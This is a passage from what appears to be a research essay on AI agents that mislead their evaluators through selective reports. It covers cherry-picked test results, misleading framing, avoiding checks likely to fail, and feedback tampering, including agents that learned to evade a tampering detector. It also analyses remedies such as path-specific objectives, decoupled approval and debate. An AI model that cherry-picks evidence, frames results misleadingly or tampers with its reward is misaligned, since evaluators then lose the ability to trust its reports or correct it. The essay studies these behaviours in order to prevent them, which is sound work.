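Suppose the program had passed nine of the ten checks and the agent again showed three passes. A trusting evaluator would become 85% confident that the program is sound, while one who saw all the results would be 97.5% confident. If the program is sound, the report reduces the trusting evaluator's squared error from 0.25 to 0.02, but the agent would have earned more reward by showing all ten results.

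It seems odd to call this tampering, because the agent followed the same reporting rule as before and only had better material to work with. Chance can also make an honest rule look like tampering. If an agent draws three checks at random from five passes and five failures, all three will be passes one time in twelve. The evaluator will then be 85% confident in a program that is probably faulty, even though nobody rigged the selection.

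A defender of the criterion can reply that it should apply to reporting rules instead of single reports, so a rule can be bad even if it sometimes leads the evaluator to the truth. Suppose the evaluator sees reports on all programs that pass at least three of the ten checks, starts each time from even odds, and assumes the results it sees are a random sample. If the agent always shows three passes, the average squared error is about 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 from no report. The error would fall to 0.14 if the agent showed three checks chosen at random, and to 0.05 if it showed all ten.

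A drawback of the reply is that nobody can tell from a single report which rule produced it, so developers have to apply the criterion to an agent's record over many tasks.

### Facts the evaluator will misread

Suppose the program is sound and passed all ten checks, but check 7 failed on the first attempt because a test server was offline. The evaluator is biased and treats any mention of a failure as proof of bad work. If the agent mentions the first attempt, the evaluator's confidence drops from over 99% to, say, 20%. The complete report makes the evaluator's beliefs less accurate, so the criterion seems to permit the agent to hide a true and relevant fact. The agent would also decide which evaluators are biased, even though it benefits from hiding failures.

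Emmons and colleagues show that even an assistant that shares a person's goals can have reason to suppress what the person sees, so this isn't just an artifact of the definition. In one example, a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions. The assistant knows which versions will work with the user's other software, but it can communicate only by removing entries from the list, so its best policy is to remove every incompatible version.

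In another example, a user makes more mistakes when two options seem close in value. The user chooses between two settings for a command, one of which is better by either 1 point or 7. The full manual gives the exact difference, while a short summary gives only the better setting. Under one version of the researchers' error model, the user picks the worse setting about 13% of the time with the manual and 2% with the summary. The user averages 3.86 points with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so a helpful assistant shows the summary. The researchers also describe an assistant that makes two similar machines look different to learn which kind the user prefers.

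This reasoning can justify withholding a lot of information. In one simulation, a user chose almost at random among five products, and the assistant did best by blocking out as many of them as it could, which in effect made the choice for the user.

The CUDA example depends on the assistant having no other way to communicate. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can send the user unlimited messages, it has an optimal policy that never suppresses observations as a way of conveying what it knows. An agent that writes a report can send such messages, so it can mention the failed first attempt and explain that the server was offline. But messages take time to read. The proof also assumes that the user responds optimally, so it doesn't apply to the biased evaluator who ignores the explanation.

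It also helps to look at the whole policy. A user who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that when interference is judged over the whole policy, there is always an optimal policy that avoids it, again if the user responds optimally. Under the three-pass rule, however, even an evaluator who knows the rule learns almost nothing.

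More importantly, these assistants gain only when the user gains, whereas an agent rewarded by the evaluator's verdict gains whenever the verdict rises. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, the assistant shares the user's goals and must install CUDA before the user decides whether to run an experiment. Its best policy is to switch on logging so that the user can see whether the installation failed. The agent that Lang and colleagues describe trains on the evaluator's approval instead, and may learn to discard the errors.

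A competent-evaluator baseline would also stop the agent from using the actual evaluator's bias as an excuse to withhold information. A competent evaluator would understand the failed first attempt, so the agent should report it, even if the actual evaluator then draws the wrong conclusion. But this baseline lets the agent exploit a biased evaluator with a complete report. If the actual evaluator is too easily impressed by technical detail, the agent can supply pages of it without misleading a competent one. Developers could require that a report would inform a competent evaluator and also check how it affects the actual one. When the two tests conflict, as they do here, it seems safer to fix the evaluator than to let the agent decide what information the evaluator can handle.

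### The same facts in different words

Writing "failed half" instead of "passed half" can change an evaluator's verdict without omitting any facts. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, classes this as "pragmatic distortion", in which technically true statements mislead through framing, selective emphasis or what they imply. The full-information benchmark can't detect it because the evaluator already has every fact. The belief it would hold after seeing everything is the belief it holds now, which depends on the wording.

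Comparing equivalent wordings can reveal a framing effect even when nobody can calculate the right score. A developer could rewrite the agent's report so that only the wording, order or emphasis changes, then give each version to a separate but similar evaluator. Suppose "passed half" earns 0.30 and "failed half" earns 0.10. Both versions report the same facts, so the 0.20 gap is the effect of framing. The results in this example support a score of only 0.006, so both scores are far too high, but the developer can measure the gap without knowing that.

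The comparison is easy to run when the evaluator is an AI model, because the same model can score each version without remembering the other. The developer would have to split human evaluators into groups, since they would remember the first version. A gap between the scores shows only that the evaluator is sensitive to wording. To find out whether the agent exploits this, the developer would check whether the agent's own wording regularly lands near the top of the range of scores.

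It isn't always clear whether two wordings are equivalent. A reader might reasonably take "failed half" as a hint that the writer expected better, and then the wording carries some information about the writer. Rewriting a long report can also add or lose facts by accident. The test doesn't identify a neutral wording either, but developers may not need one. They could convert all results to a fixed format before scoring, or average the scores of several rewrites, so that the agent gains less from its choice of words.

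### When nobody knows the answer

Lang et al.'s measure compares the evaluator's estimate with the true return, and Abdulhai et al.'s compares the listener's beliefs with the facts about, for example, the house. An evaluator who needs the report to learn whether the program is sound can't apply either measure, because both require already knowing the truth.

Developers can sometimes use tasks with known answers, such as programs in which they have planted faults. Abdulhai and colleagues used their measure as a penalty in training on the house-showing task, for which they had written the facts themselves. Their score for misleading the listener fell from 0.49 in a standard model to 0.11 in the best of the trained models. The average task reward also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40, though both figures varied widely between conversations. The criterion can therefore guide training when the truth is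 available. It is unclear whether an agent would behave the same way on tasks without known answers, especially if it can tell the two kinds of task apart.

The full-information benchmark requires only what the agent saw, not the truth about the program, so a second evaluator could read the complete log and developers could compare the two verdicts. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of misleading reports by AI agents, also uses the record of what the agent did. It counts silence as concealment only if the agent knew the omitted fact, the fact was material, and the response would leave the user with a false understanding. Reading the complete log of a long task takes a lot of work, but developers could do it for a sample of reports. Lang and colleagues mention mixing evaluations based on full observation with less demanding ones based on partial observation.

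The standard could instead be the agent's own belief, as in the functional definition. This standard can be applied without knowing the truth, but it requires a reliable way to find out what the agent believes, which Lang and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

A benchmark based on what the agent saw also misses the case where an agent suspects a fault and avoids running the check that would reveal it. The agent then has no result to leave out, so even a second evaluator with the complete log would reach the same mistaken verdict as the first.

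## The view that the agent's incentive and the causal path decide

An agent that avoids such a check still gains reward in a way unrelated to the quality of its program. Under the path-based criterion, this is tampering because the agent should have had no incentive to use that causal route. Applying the criterion requires identifying the routes from an agent's choices to its reward and deciding which of them should count.

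### Drawing the routes to reward

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) represents these routes as a diagram of nodes and arrows. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, a utility node for what the agent maximises, and chance nodes for everything else. Most arrows show causal influence, but an arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses.

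In the ten-check example, the agent's work affects the quality of the program, which affects the check results. The report depends on those results and on which of them the agent chooses to show. The report affects the evaluator's belief, and that belief determines the reward.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, a formal version of wanting to influence something as a means to an end. Suppose an agent has made its best choice, and a variable X in the diagram is then changed to the value it would have had under a different choice d, while the other effects of the actual choice stay the same. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if this change would alter its expected utility under every optimal policy. In symbols, the condition is E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U], where both expectations are conditional on what the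 agent knew when it chose.

With a trusting evaluator, the agent's best report shows three passes and earns a reward of 0.85. If the evaluator instead held the belief it would have formed after a full report, the reward would be 0.006. The two rewards differ, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the evaluator's belief.

Designers can often skip this calculation, because Everitt and colleagues prove that a simple graphical test is enough. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to utility. Without such a path, there is no incentive, whatever the numerical values. A path makes an incentive possible but not certain, because the influence along an arrow may be zero or too weak to matter.

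The main example is an algorithm that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they can also change the user's opinions, and a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. The causal diagram therefore contains a path from posts through changed opinions to clicks. The proposed remedy is to reward the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The algorithm can still earn reward by choosing posts that suit those preferences, but it no longer gains by changing the user's opinions.

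This approach lets designers examine a training set-up before any agent exists, without knowing what a particular agent intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns only whether optimal policies would benefit from controlling a variable. The two concepts nevertheless share the same graphical criteria.

The test can't compare the strength of two incentives, and designers have to know the causal structure to use it. Whenever an evaluator reads a report and sets the reward, the evaluator's belief lies on a path from the agent's choice to its reward, so the test gives the same result whether the agent cherry-picks or shows everything. Designers therefore have to decide which influence on the belief is acceptable.

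### Removing the incentive to barge

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose that designers mark some parts of the agent's environment as "delicate". A delicate part is both subtle, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning deliberate influence on it can easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

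A part of the environment can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no ethical ranking of its states, or designers may not trust themselves to write one down. The law may forbid rewarding influence on it, as with the market price of an asset. Designers may want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without considering the political consequences. A reward may also be impossible to enforce, because an agent that has altered its reward function may have removed the penalty for altering it.

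An evaluator's belief is clearly manipulable. It is less obvious that the belief is subtle, in the sense that it's hard to say what a good one would be, because everyone can agree that an accurate belief is better than an inaccurate one. But accuracy is hard to enforce, since an evaluator who doesn't know that a report has misled them won't deduct points for it.

A path-specific objective scores an action only by the effects on reward that travel along approved causal paths, whereas ordinary training counts all of its effects on reward. Designers choose a default action ā and work out the value, Z_ā, that the delicate state Z would have had if the agent had taken it. They then score each candidate action a by the return it would produce with Z held at that value, U(π, Z_ā, a), where π is the policy the agent is expected to follow afterwards. Since Z_ā is the same for every candidate action,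 the agent can't raise its score by changing Z.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short route gives 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent barges the person into a river, takes the short route and earns 10. The path-specific agent's score is calculated as though the person were still blocking the short route, which would then earn nothing, so it takes the long route and earns 1.

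In this simple case, an 11-point penalty for barging would also work, because barging would then earn −1. Path-specific objectives are meant for cases where designers don't know how to write such a penalty.

The agent doesn't try to keep the person on the path, and it will take the shorter route if the person falls into the river for some other reason. *Human Control* (2023) describes a similar objective for shutdown. The agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction but ignores its own influence on whether the instruction comes, so it has no incentive to prevent or cause the instruction.

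### Holding the evaluator's belief fixed

The barging example doesn't show how to treat an evaluator's belief. If designers don't mark the belief as delicate, the path-specific objective changes nothing, and cherry-picking still earns 0.85.

Suppose designers do mark the belief as delicate, and the default action is to send no report. The reward is then calculated as if the evaluator's belief stayed at 0.5. The agent has no incentive to cherry-pick, because every report earns 0.5. But the agent also learns nothing from the feedback, because sound and faulty programs earn the same reward. A different default action would change the number, but it would still be the same for every report and every program.

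In the recommendation example, posts can affect clicks without changing the user's opinions, so blocking the path through changed opinions leaves another path open. But in the ten-check example, the program's quality affects the reward only through the evaluator's belief. If designers could measure quality another way, they could use that measure to set the reward and wouldn't need the evaluator's judgement.

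### Holding the reporting rule fixed

A better solution is to separate the check results from the rule for choosing which results to show, which together determine the report. Designers want the agent to influence the evaluator's belief by improving the program, and therefore the results, without gaining from changes to the rule. So they can hold the rule fixed and let the belief respond to the results.

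Suppose the default rule is to draw three of the ten results at random and show them, pass or fail. The agent can still write its own report, but its reward is the belief an evaluator would form after seeing those three results. The evaluator knows the results were drawn at random, so it interprets them correctly.

There are 120 ways to draw three results from ten. For the faulty program with five passes and five failures, 10 of these draws contain three passes, 50 contain two, 50 contain one and 10 contain none. The evaluator's belief that the program is sound would be 0.85, 0.39, 0.07 or 0.01 respectively, so the average reward is 0.26. For a program with nine passes, 84 draws contain three passes and 36 contain two, so the average reward is 0.72.

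| What determines the reward | Five passes out of ten | Nine passes out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| A trusting evaluator reads three passes picked by the agent | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The evaluator's belief stays at its starting value | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| An evaluator reads three results drawn at random | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| An evaluator reads all ten results | 0.006 | 0.975 |

Under the random rule, the agent can increase its reward by improving the program but not by cherry-picking. With a trusting evaluator, cherry-picking also removes the incentive to improve the program beyond three passes, because three are enough to earn the maximum reward of 0.85.

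Developers could use this rule if they had the log. A program would draw the three results, and an evaluator who hadn't read the agent's report would score them. If the evaluator had read the report, the agent could again influence the reward through its choice of facts.

Yang (2026), in *Resist and Update*, similarly separates the influences on the system that writes the report. Yang wants a language model's reports to respond to genuine evidence but not to pressure, phrasing or prestige. On one benchmark, an intervention on the model's internal workings achieved both aims almost perfectly. Yang treats this result as an upper bound that depends on having a suitable reference for comparison, and doesn't claim the method is ready for use. As with the fixed reporting rule, someone first has to decide which influences are legitimate.

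### What the fixed rule costs

Someone has to choose the default rule, and the choice affects how well the reward measures the work. With three random results, the faulty program still earns an average of 0.26, compared with 0.006 under the full-information benchmark. Showing all ten results would remove this error, but may not be practical for a task that produces thousands. Random selection also works poorly when the results aren't comparable. For example, an evaluator would probably learn very little from three random lines of a long research project's log.

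Farquhar and colleagues suggest basing the default on a policy that designers trust. For reports, a careful person or a simpler AI system could supply this default by summarising the agent's results. However, designers would then need a reliable reporter before they could train the agent, and the reward would depend on that reporter's judgement about what matters.

The fixed rule also removes the agent's incentive to choose the most informative facts. Suppose check 7 tests whether the program deletes the user's files. A good report would always mention a failure on this check, but a random draw of three includes it only 30% of the time. The agent's own report no longer affects its reward, so it gains nothing by mentioning the failure. Designers who want useful reports would have to train for them separately, for example by rewarding reports that bring an evaluator's belief close to the full-information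 benchmark.

Finally, the agent may still be able to choose which checks to run. If it replaces the difficult checks with ones that any program would pass, all three randomly drawn results will be passes. An evaluator who thinks these are ordinary checks will again be 85% confident, even though the reporting rule is fair.

Designers could prevent this by fixing the list of checks in advance. That is reasonable for a standard test suite but much less so for open-ended research, where choosing informative experiments is a large part of the work. Whether the agent's choice of experiments counts as doing the work or as managing the evaluator depends on why it made the choice, and the same experiment could serve both purposes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a general version of this problem, which is that in real settings it is often unclear how to divide the world into the variables a causal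 diagram needs.

The path-based criterion can therefore explain what is wrong with avoiding a check that is likely to fail. But a path-specific objective will prevent this only if designers have separated the choice to avoid the check from the legitimate work and blocked the path from that choice to reward.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier methods for preventing tampering are special cases of their approach. One is decoupled approval, which Uesato, Kumar and colleagues described in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). At each step, the agent independently samples two actions from the same policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to score the other, and is trained only on that score.

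Suppose one of the available actions presses a button that adds 0.3 to the supervisor's score. In ordinary training, pressing the button increases the score for pressing the button, so the agent learns to do it. With decoupled approval, the extra 0.3 goes to whichever action the agent asked about. Since the agent chose that action independently of the one it took, the bonus doesn't favour any action on average.

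Uesato and colleagues prove that the policy-gradient version of their method, which directly adjusts the probability of each action, has the same expected update as training on uncorrupted approval. They assume that tampering adds the same amount to the score for every action the agent could ask about.

The method was tested in a 3D game where agents collect apples. The feedback is stored as the distance between two movable blocks, so an agent can change its feedback by pushing them.

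| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The comparison with approval training that wasn't decoupled shows that much of the improvement came from training on approval for each action instead of long-term reward, though decoupling reduced tampering further. The agent trained with the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which often avoided detection. The results are averages over only two training runs, and the simulated supervisor already knew which actions were good.

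A selective report doesn't satisfy the assumption behind the proof, because showing three passes raises the supervisor's opinion of this report without adding the same amount to every other report's score. Uesato and colleagues call actions that specifically increase their own scores "self-aggrandizing" and accept that such actions violate the assumption. They suspect the method may still work if these actions are sufficiently unlikely. That seems doubtful for reports, since almost any report can affect how favourably an evaluator judges it.

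The supervisor also needs to know what the agent is proposing. The supervisor can say no if the agent asks, "Should I show three passes and omit five failures?" But if the agent submits only the proposed report, the supervisor sees the same three passes as the evaluator in the original example and may make the same mistake. Decoupling separates the action the agent takes from the action it asks about, but the agent can still leave information out of its question.

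*MONA* (2025) describes a related method that trains an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful each action will be later. The agent then has no incentive to take a step just because it will enable a trick several steps later. The method could help when an agent chooses easy checks early in a task to make its final report look good, provided the overseer can recognise the poor choice of checks. It would not stop the agent from slanting the final report, because that takes only one step.

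### Asking what the evaluator would have wanted

Everitt and colleagues discuss another special case, counterfactual reward, in their paper on reward tampering. The agent maximises the reward function that would have existed if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, the safe policy might be to visit the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the reward function to favour diamonds, so it collects diamonds. It doesn't gain by stepping on the tiles that change the actual function, because those changes wouldn't have happened under the safe policy.

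This could help when developers train a reward model on evaluators' verdicts. They could use verdicts about a trusted reporter's reports, so that the agent's reports couldn't distort the training data. But the finished reward model would still have to score the agent's reports, and the agent could inflate its score by showing only three passes. The method protects the reward function from tampering but doesn't ensure that its input is a fair selection of facts.

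Counterfactual reward also has a drawback. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy. For example, an evaluator might discover a new kind of misleading report by reading the agent's work and start scoring such reports lower. If a trusted reporter would never have written such a report, the counterfactual reward function might not include this correction.

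### What an agent can do without an incentive

Path-specific objectives can be hard to calculate. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify the path-specific effects these objectives require, except for effects within a single time step. This is because the same event may affect reward through both an approved path and a blocked one. The calculation then requires the event to have its actual effect along one path and its default effect along the other, but no single experiment can produce both.

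The fixed reporting rule avoids this problem for a single report on completed work, because developers can draw a new sample from the existing results. A long conversation is harder because the agent's first report may change the evaluator's questions, which change what work the agent does next. To calculate the reward under a different reporting rule, developers would have to predict how the whole conversation would have gone.

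Designers can calculate path-specific effects in a simulator, or approximate them with extra assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, predicting how the delicate state would normally change, or keeping it at its current value. Any of these methods removes the incentive to control the delicate state as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action, even if the estimate is inaccurate.

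Removing the incentive doesn't stop the agent from influencing the delicate state by accident. Farquhar and colleagues show this in a simulation where recommendation systems choose articles for users. The users become more interested in whatever topics they see, and the training process periodically replaces the worst systems with copies of the best. The researchers treat users' preferences as delicate, so the process no longer favours systems for changing them.

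All three approximations reduced but did not eliminate the change in users' preferences. They did not meaningfully reduce accuracy, and they added less than 15% to the training time. Even a system that chose articles at random changed preferences, because users came to prefer what they happened to see. An accurate system changed them faster, because it repeatedly showed users the topics they already liked.

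Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, stability. A delicate state is stable if influence without an incentive is unlikely to cause harm. Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the state is stable. Designers can rarely prove stability, though one counterexample is enough to disprove it.

An agent might leave out failures because it learned to write short, positive summaries from other people's reports, even if it gains nothing by doing so. The evaluator would still overestimate the program, so the omission is illegitimate under the belief-based criterion. It isn't tampering under the path-based criterion, because the agent didn't gain reward through a forbidden route.

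## The view that an opponent should correct one-sided reports

An omission can mislead the evaluator even if the agent gained nothing by it. A second AI system that had seen the same results could point out the omission, whatever the reason for it. On this view, an agent may argue one-sidedly, and this becomes a problem only when no opponent can tell the evaluator what is missing.

### How debate works

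Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose using such opponents to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge, told for example to choose the agent that said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss.

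In one example, two agents argue over where a judge should go on holiday, one for Alaska and the other for Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge prefers it until the first agent points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second agent replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Each statement leaves out a fact that the next one supplies. The exchange ends when one agent believes nothing it could add would change the judge's mind.

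The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. If the claim holds, they hope training will lead both agents to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

A selective report may contain no lie to refute. The researchers therefore suggest telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the other agent has exposed, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered. One exposed flaw should be enough for an agent to lose, however good its other points. This rule keeps debates short, because the agents can go straight to the point they most disagree about. But human judges may find the rule unnatural. If an agent makes one emotionally convincing point and one misleading point, the judge may still believe the first after the opponent has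 exposed the second.

Developers only need to run the debate during training. Afterwards, the agent can answer without an opponent, so users depend on the habits it learned during debate.

### A game of selected pixels

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Their game directly models selective presentation, because the debaters can reveal only true facts but choose which ones.

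Two debaters see an image of a digit that the judge cannot see. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge has seen four or six. The judge is a neural network, and in the main version the debater whose digit it rates more likely wins. Because the network was trained on randomly chosen pixels, it treats the debaters' choices as a random sample, as the trusting evaluator does in the ten-check example.

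| Pixels shown | Accuracy on random pixels | Accuracy in debate, claims not fixed | Accuracy in debate, claims fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| Six | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In one version of the game, the dishonest debater must name its digit before either debater reveals a pixel. Without this rule, it wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, so it can change its claim during the game. The rule helps the honest debater, who can look for pixels that rule out the named digit.

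The honest debater also won more often when it moved second and so had the last word. With four pixels and no fixed claims, it won 68.4% of games when moving second and 51.0% when moving first. With six pixels and fixed claims, the difference was much smaller, at 90.4% and 87.4% respectively.

The game has no condition in which a lone debater chooses every pixel, which would correspond to an agent that reports without an opponent. The results therefore show that the judge did better with debate than with a random sample of the same size, but not how much an opponent can reduce the errors caused by one-sided selection. The debaters were also unusually strong, because they searched thousands of possible continuations before each move and could consult the judge during the search.

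The debaters were also allowed to reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, never blank ones. Successful lies mostly claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, a dishonest debater could often convince the judge that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues think the restriction probably explains this, since an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by revealing a blank pixel where an 8 would have a stroke.

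Exposing an omission in a report often requires the same kind of evidence. In the reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied, for example, to reveal that the agent never opened a file, an opponent must be able to show that the log has no record of the agent opening it.

### An opponent for the ten-check report

Suppose again that the agent's program passed five of ten checks and the agent shows three passes. An opponent that has seen all ten results may now show up to three failures. The agent's reward is how strongly the judge believes the program is sound, and the opponent's is how strongly the judge believes it is faulty.

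If the judge simply counts the evidence, three passes and three failures multiply the odds that the program is sound by 1.8³ × 0.2³ ≈ 0.047. The judge then gives a 4.5% probability that the program is sound, compared with the trusting evaluator's 85%.

Now suppose the program passed nine of the ten checks. The opponent can show only one failure, and a judge who simply counts the reported results gets odds of 1.8³ × 0.2 ≈ 1.17, or a 54% belief that the program is sound. If it is sound, this judge is further from the truth than one who never heard the opponent. But a more careful judge reasons that the opponent would have shown a second failure if there had been one, so the other nine checks must have passed. This judge's belief rises to 97.5%, the same as with the complete log.

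The careful judge learns less when the program passed five checks, because both sides use their full allowance. The judge sees three passes and three failures and can infer only that the program passed between three and seven checks. A total in that range is about 0.08 times as likely for a sound program as for a faulty one, so the judge's belief that the program is sound is 7.3%.

The table's last column shows the average squared error over all programs that pass at least three checks, calculated the same way as for the reporting rules discussed earlier.

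| What the judge relies on | Belief after five passes | Belief after nine passes | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's three passes, taken for a random sample | 85% | 85% | 0.37 |
| Debate, simple counting | 4.5% | 54% | 0.15 |
| Debate, with inferences from what the opponent didn't show | 7.3% | 97.5% | 0.06 |
| All ten results | 0.6% | 97.5% | 0.05 |

The opponent makes even a naive judge much more accurate on average. It also gives the agent a reason to improve the program, since a counting judge's belief is 4.5% with three failures, 19% with two, 54% with one and 85% with none. However, the agent gains nothing by reducing the failures from five to four, because the opponent can still show three.

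### When competition helps

Economists have studied the same problem in courts, markets and politics. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) ask whether competition between parties with verifiable information brings out everything relevant. They find that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows enough about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. Otherwise, competition is not generally enough, but it can reduce or even eliminate the need for prior knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

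The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the mechanism by saying that everything comes out if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. In the ten-check example, if neither side has a limit on what it can show, the agent shows every pass and the opponent shows every failure. The judge can then reach the full-information belief by counting, without thinking about anyone's motives. If both systems earned more when the judge's belief rose, neither would show a failure.

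If each debater can present only three results, the judge has to infer what they left out. A judge may therefore need less sophistication when the debaters can present more. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where debaters can state only elementary features of the world. In that model, debate favours the truth if there is time for every relevant argument. In shorter debates, a debater can gain on some questions by stalling, confusing the judge or exploiting the judge's biases.

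Instead of relying on an opponent, designers could have a neutral investigator gather the evidence, much as the fixed reporting rule draws results at random. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin models arbitration and finds that hearing both parties is strictly better than having the arbitrator investigate, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) compare a decision based on each side's most favourable evidence with one based on the average of a neutral sample, and find that neither method is always better.

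The ten-check example agrees with Kobayashi and Froeb. A judge who sees six results drawn at random has an average squared error of about 0.09. In a debate that reveals up to six results, the error is 0.15 if the judge simply counts them and 0.06 if the judge draws the right inferences. The MNIST judge gained from debate without such inferences, probably because some pixels reveal much more than others and the honest debater could choose them. In the ten-check example, every check is equally informative, so a counting judge gains nothing from the debaters' ability to choose.

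### What silence admits

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study how much a judge can learn when debaters can say very little. In their model, five facts each favour one of two sides, which gives 32 possible situations. The judge wants to decide for the side that more facts favour. Both debaters know all five facts, but they cannot lie and can cite only facts that favour their own side. The judge hears two facts in total and decides by a rule fixed in advance.

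| Format | Judge's rule | Wrong verdicts in 32 situations |
|---|---|---|
| One debater cites two facts | Any two facts win | 10 |
| One debater cites two facts | Both facts must come from 1–3, or both from 4–5 | 4 |
| Both debaters cite one fact at the same time | Best available rule | 5 on average |
| One debater cites a fact and the other replies | Best available rule | 3 |

If a speaker can win by presenting any two facts, the judge is wrong in all ten situations where exactly two facts favour the speaker. Requiring both facts to come from the same group reduces these errors from ten to four, because only four of the ten possible pairs fall within one group. A speaker favoured by a majority of the facts can still always win, because any three facts include two from the same group.

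The better rule therefore prevents six errors without an opponent, and adding an opponent who can reply prevents only one more. If the opponent has to speak at the same time as the speaker, the result is worse than under the best rule for a lone speaker. This comparison puts debate at a disadvantage, because the total stays at two facts and the opponent takes one of the speaker's turns. Still, it suggests that designers should put at least as much work into the judge's rule as into finding an opponent.

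Under the best rule for replies, the judge treats an opponent's failure to cite certain facts as an admission that those facts favour the first debater. For example, if the first debater cites fact 1, the opponent can win only by citing fact 2. If the opponent cites fact 4 instead, the judge concludes that fact 2 favours the first debater. Fact 2 matters because the rule requires the opponent to cite it if possible. It is no better as evidence than fact 4, since the facts are independent and equally important.

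People may have some intuition for this. Glazer and Rubinstein described a debate about which of two television channels is better, in which one side cites an expert report on Tuesday's programmes. They asked 58 students whether Wednesday's or Thursday's report would be the better reply, and about 69% chose Wednesday's. Someone who replies with Thursday's report seems to admit that Wednesday's favours the other side. But the students chose an argument rather than judged one, and Glazer and Rubinstein say that more experiments are needed.

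A debate rule that is easy to explain can lead to more errors than hearing only one speaker. Suppose the five facts each concern a different city, two in the Far East and three elsewhere. A judge could require the opponent to answer each fact with one about another city in the same group. This rule produces seven errors, while the best rule for a lone speaker, which can use the same two groups, produces four.

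Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a debate in which a debater can make claims as well as cite facts, and the judge always reaches the right verdict. The first debater has to list three facts that it says are in its favour, and the opponent wins if it can show that one of them isn't. The first debater can lie about the list, but the opponent can refute a false list by proving a single fact, so the judge sees proof of one fact at most.

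Irving and colleagues saw the same effect in an informal game in which two people argued about whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. Each player could reveal one pixel to the judge. A player could also claim that a certain pixel was green without revealing it, and the judge could accept the claim if the opponent didn't reveal that pixel to disprove it. The researchers report that lying was extremely difficult once the players understood the game, although they had not yet run a formal experiment.

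### Too many results to show

Examples from each side become uninformative when there are many to choose from. Suppose the program goes through 1,000 checks instead of ten. A sound program will fail about 100 of them and a faulty one about 500, so the agent can always find three passes and the opponent three failures. A judge who only counts the passes and failures shown will then give every program a 4.5% chance of being sound, while one who understands how the debaters choose will stay at 50%.

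The debaters can avoid this by arguing about a total. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. Their method for settling large counts, which they illustrate with prime numbers, would also work for a test log.

The agent claims that 900 of the 1,000 checks passed and gives a separate count for each half of the log. If the total is wrong, either the two counts don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong. The opponent points to a wrong count, and the agent splits that half in two and gives a count for each part. After ten divisions, they are arguing about a single check. The judge only has to add the counts and look up that check.

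The agent's claim covers every check, so it can't cherry-pick results without making a false claim, and an opponent with the log can locate any false count. For a simple test log, a computer program could do the counting without a debate. The method would be more useful when each item needs judgement, such as when counting how many of 1,000 sources support a conclusion. But the judge has to understand how the debaters divide the material, and a longer log needs more rounds.

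When a strong argument combines several weak pieces of evidence, debaters could state how confident they are in each point, as Irving and colleagues suggest. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. Irving and colleagues warn that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, so this approach needs testing.

Simulations of random processes are harder still. An agent could present a run in which each step is plausible but the final result is very unlikely. The opponent could reply with another plausible run that points to a different conclusion. That reply might correctly show that individual runs can't settle the question, but an opponent could also use it to discredit a reasonable example. Irving and colleagues leave the problem open.

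### What the opponent has to know and want

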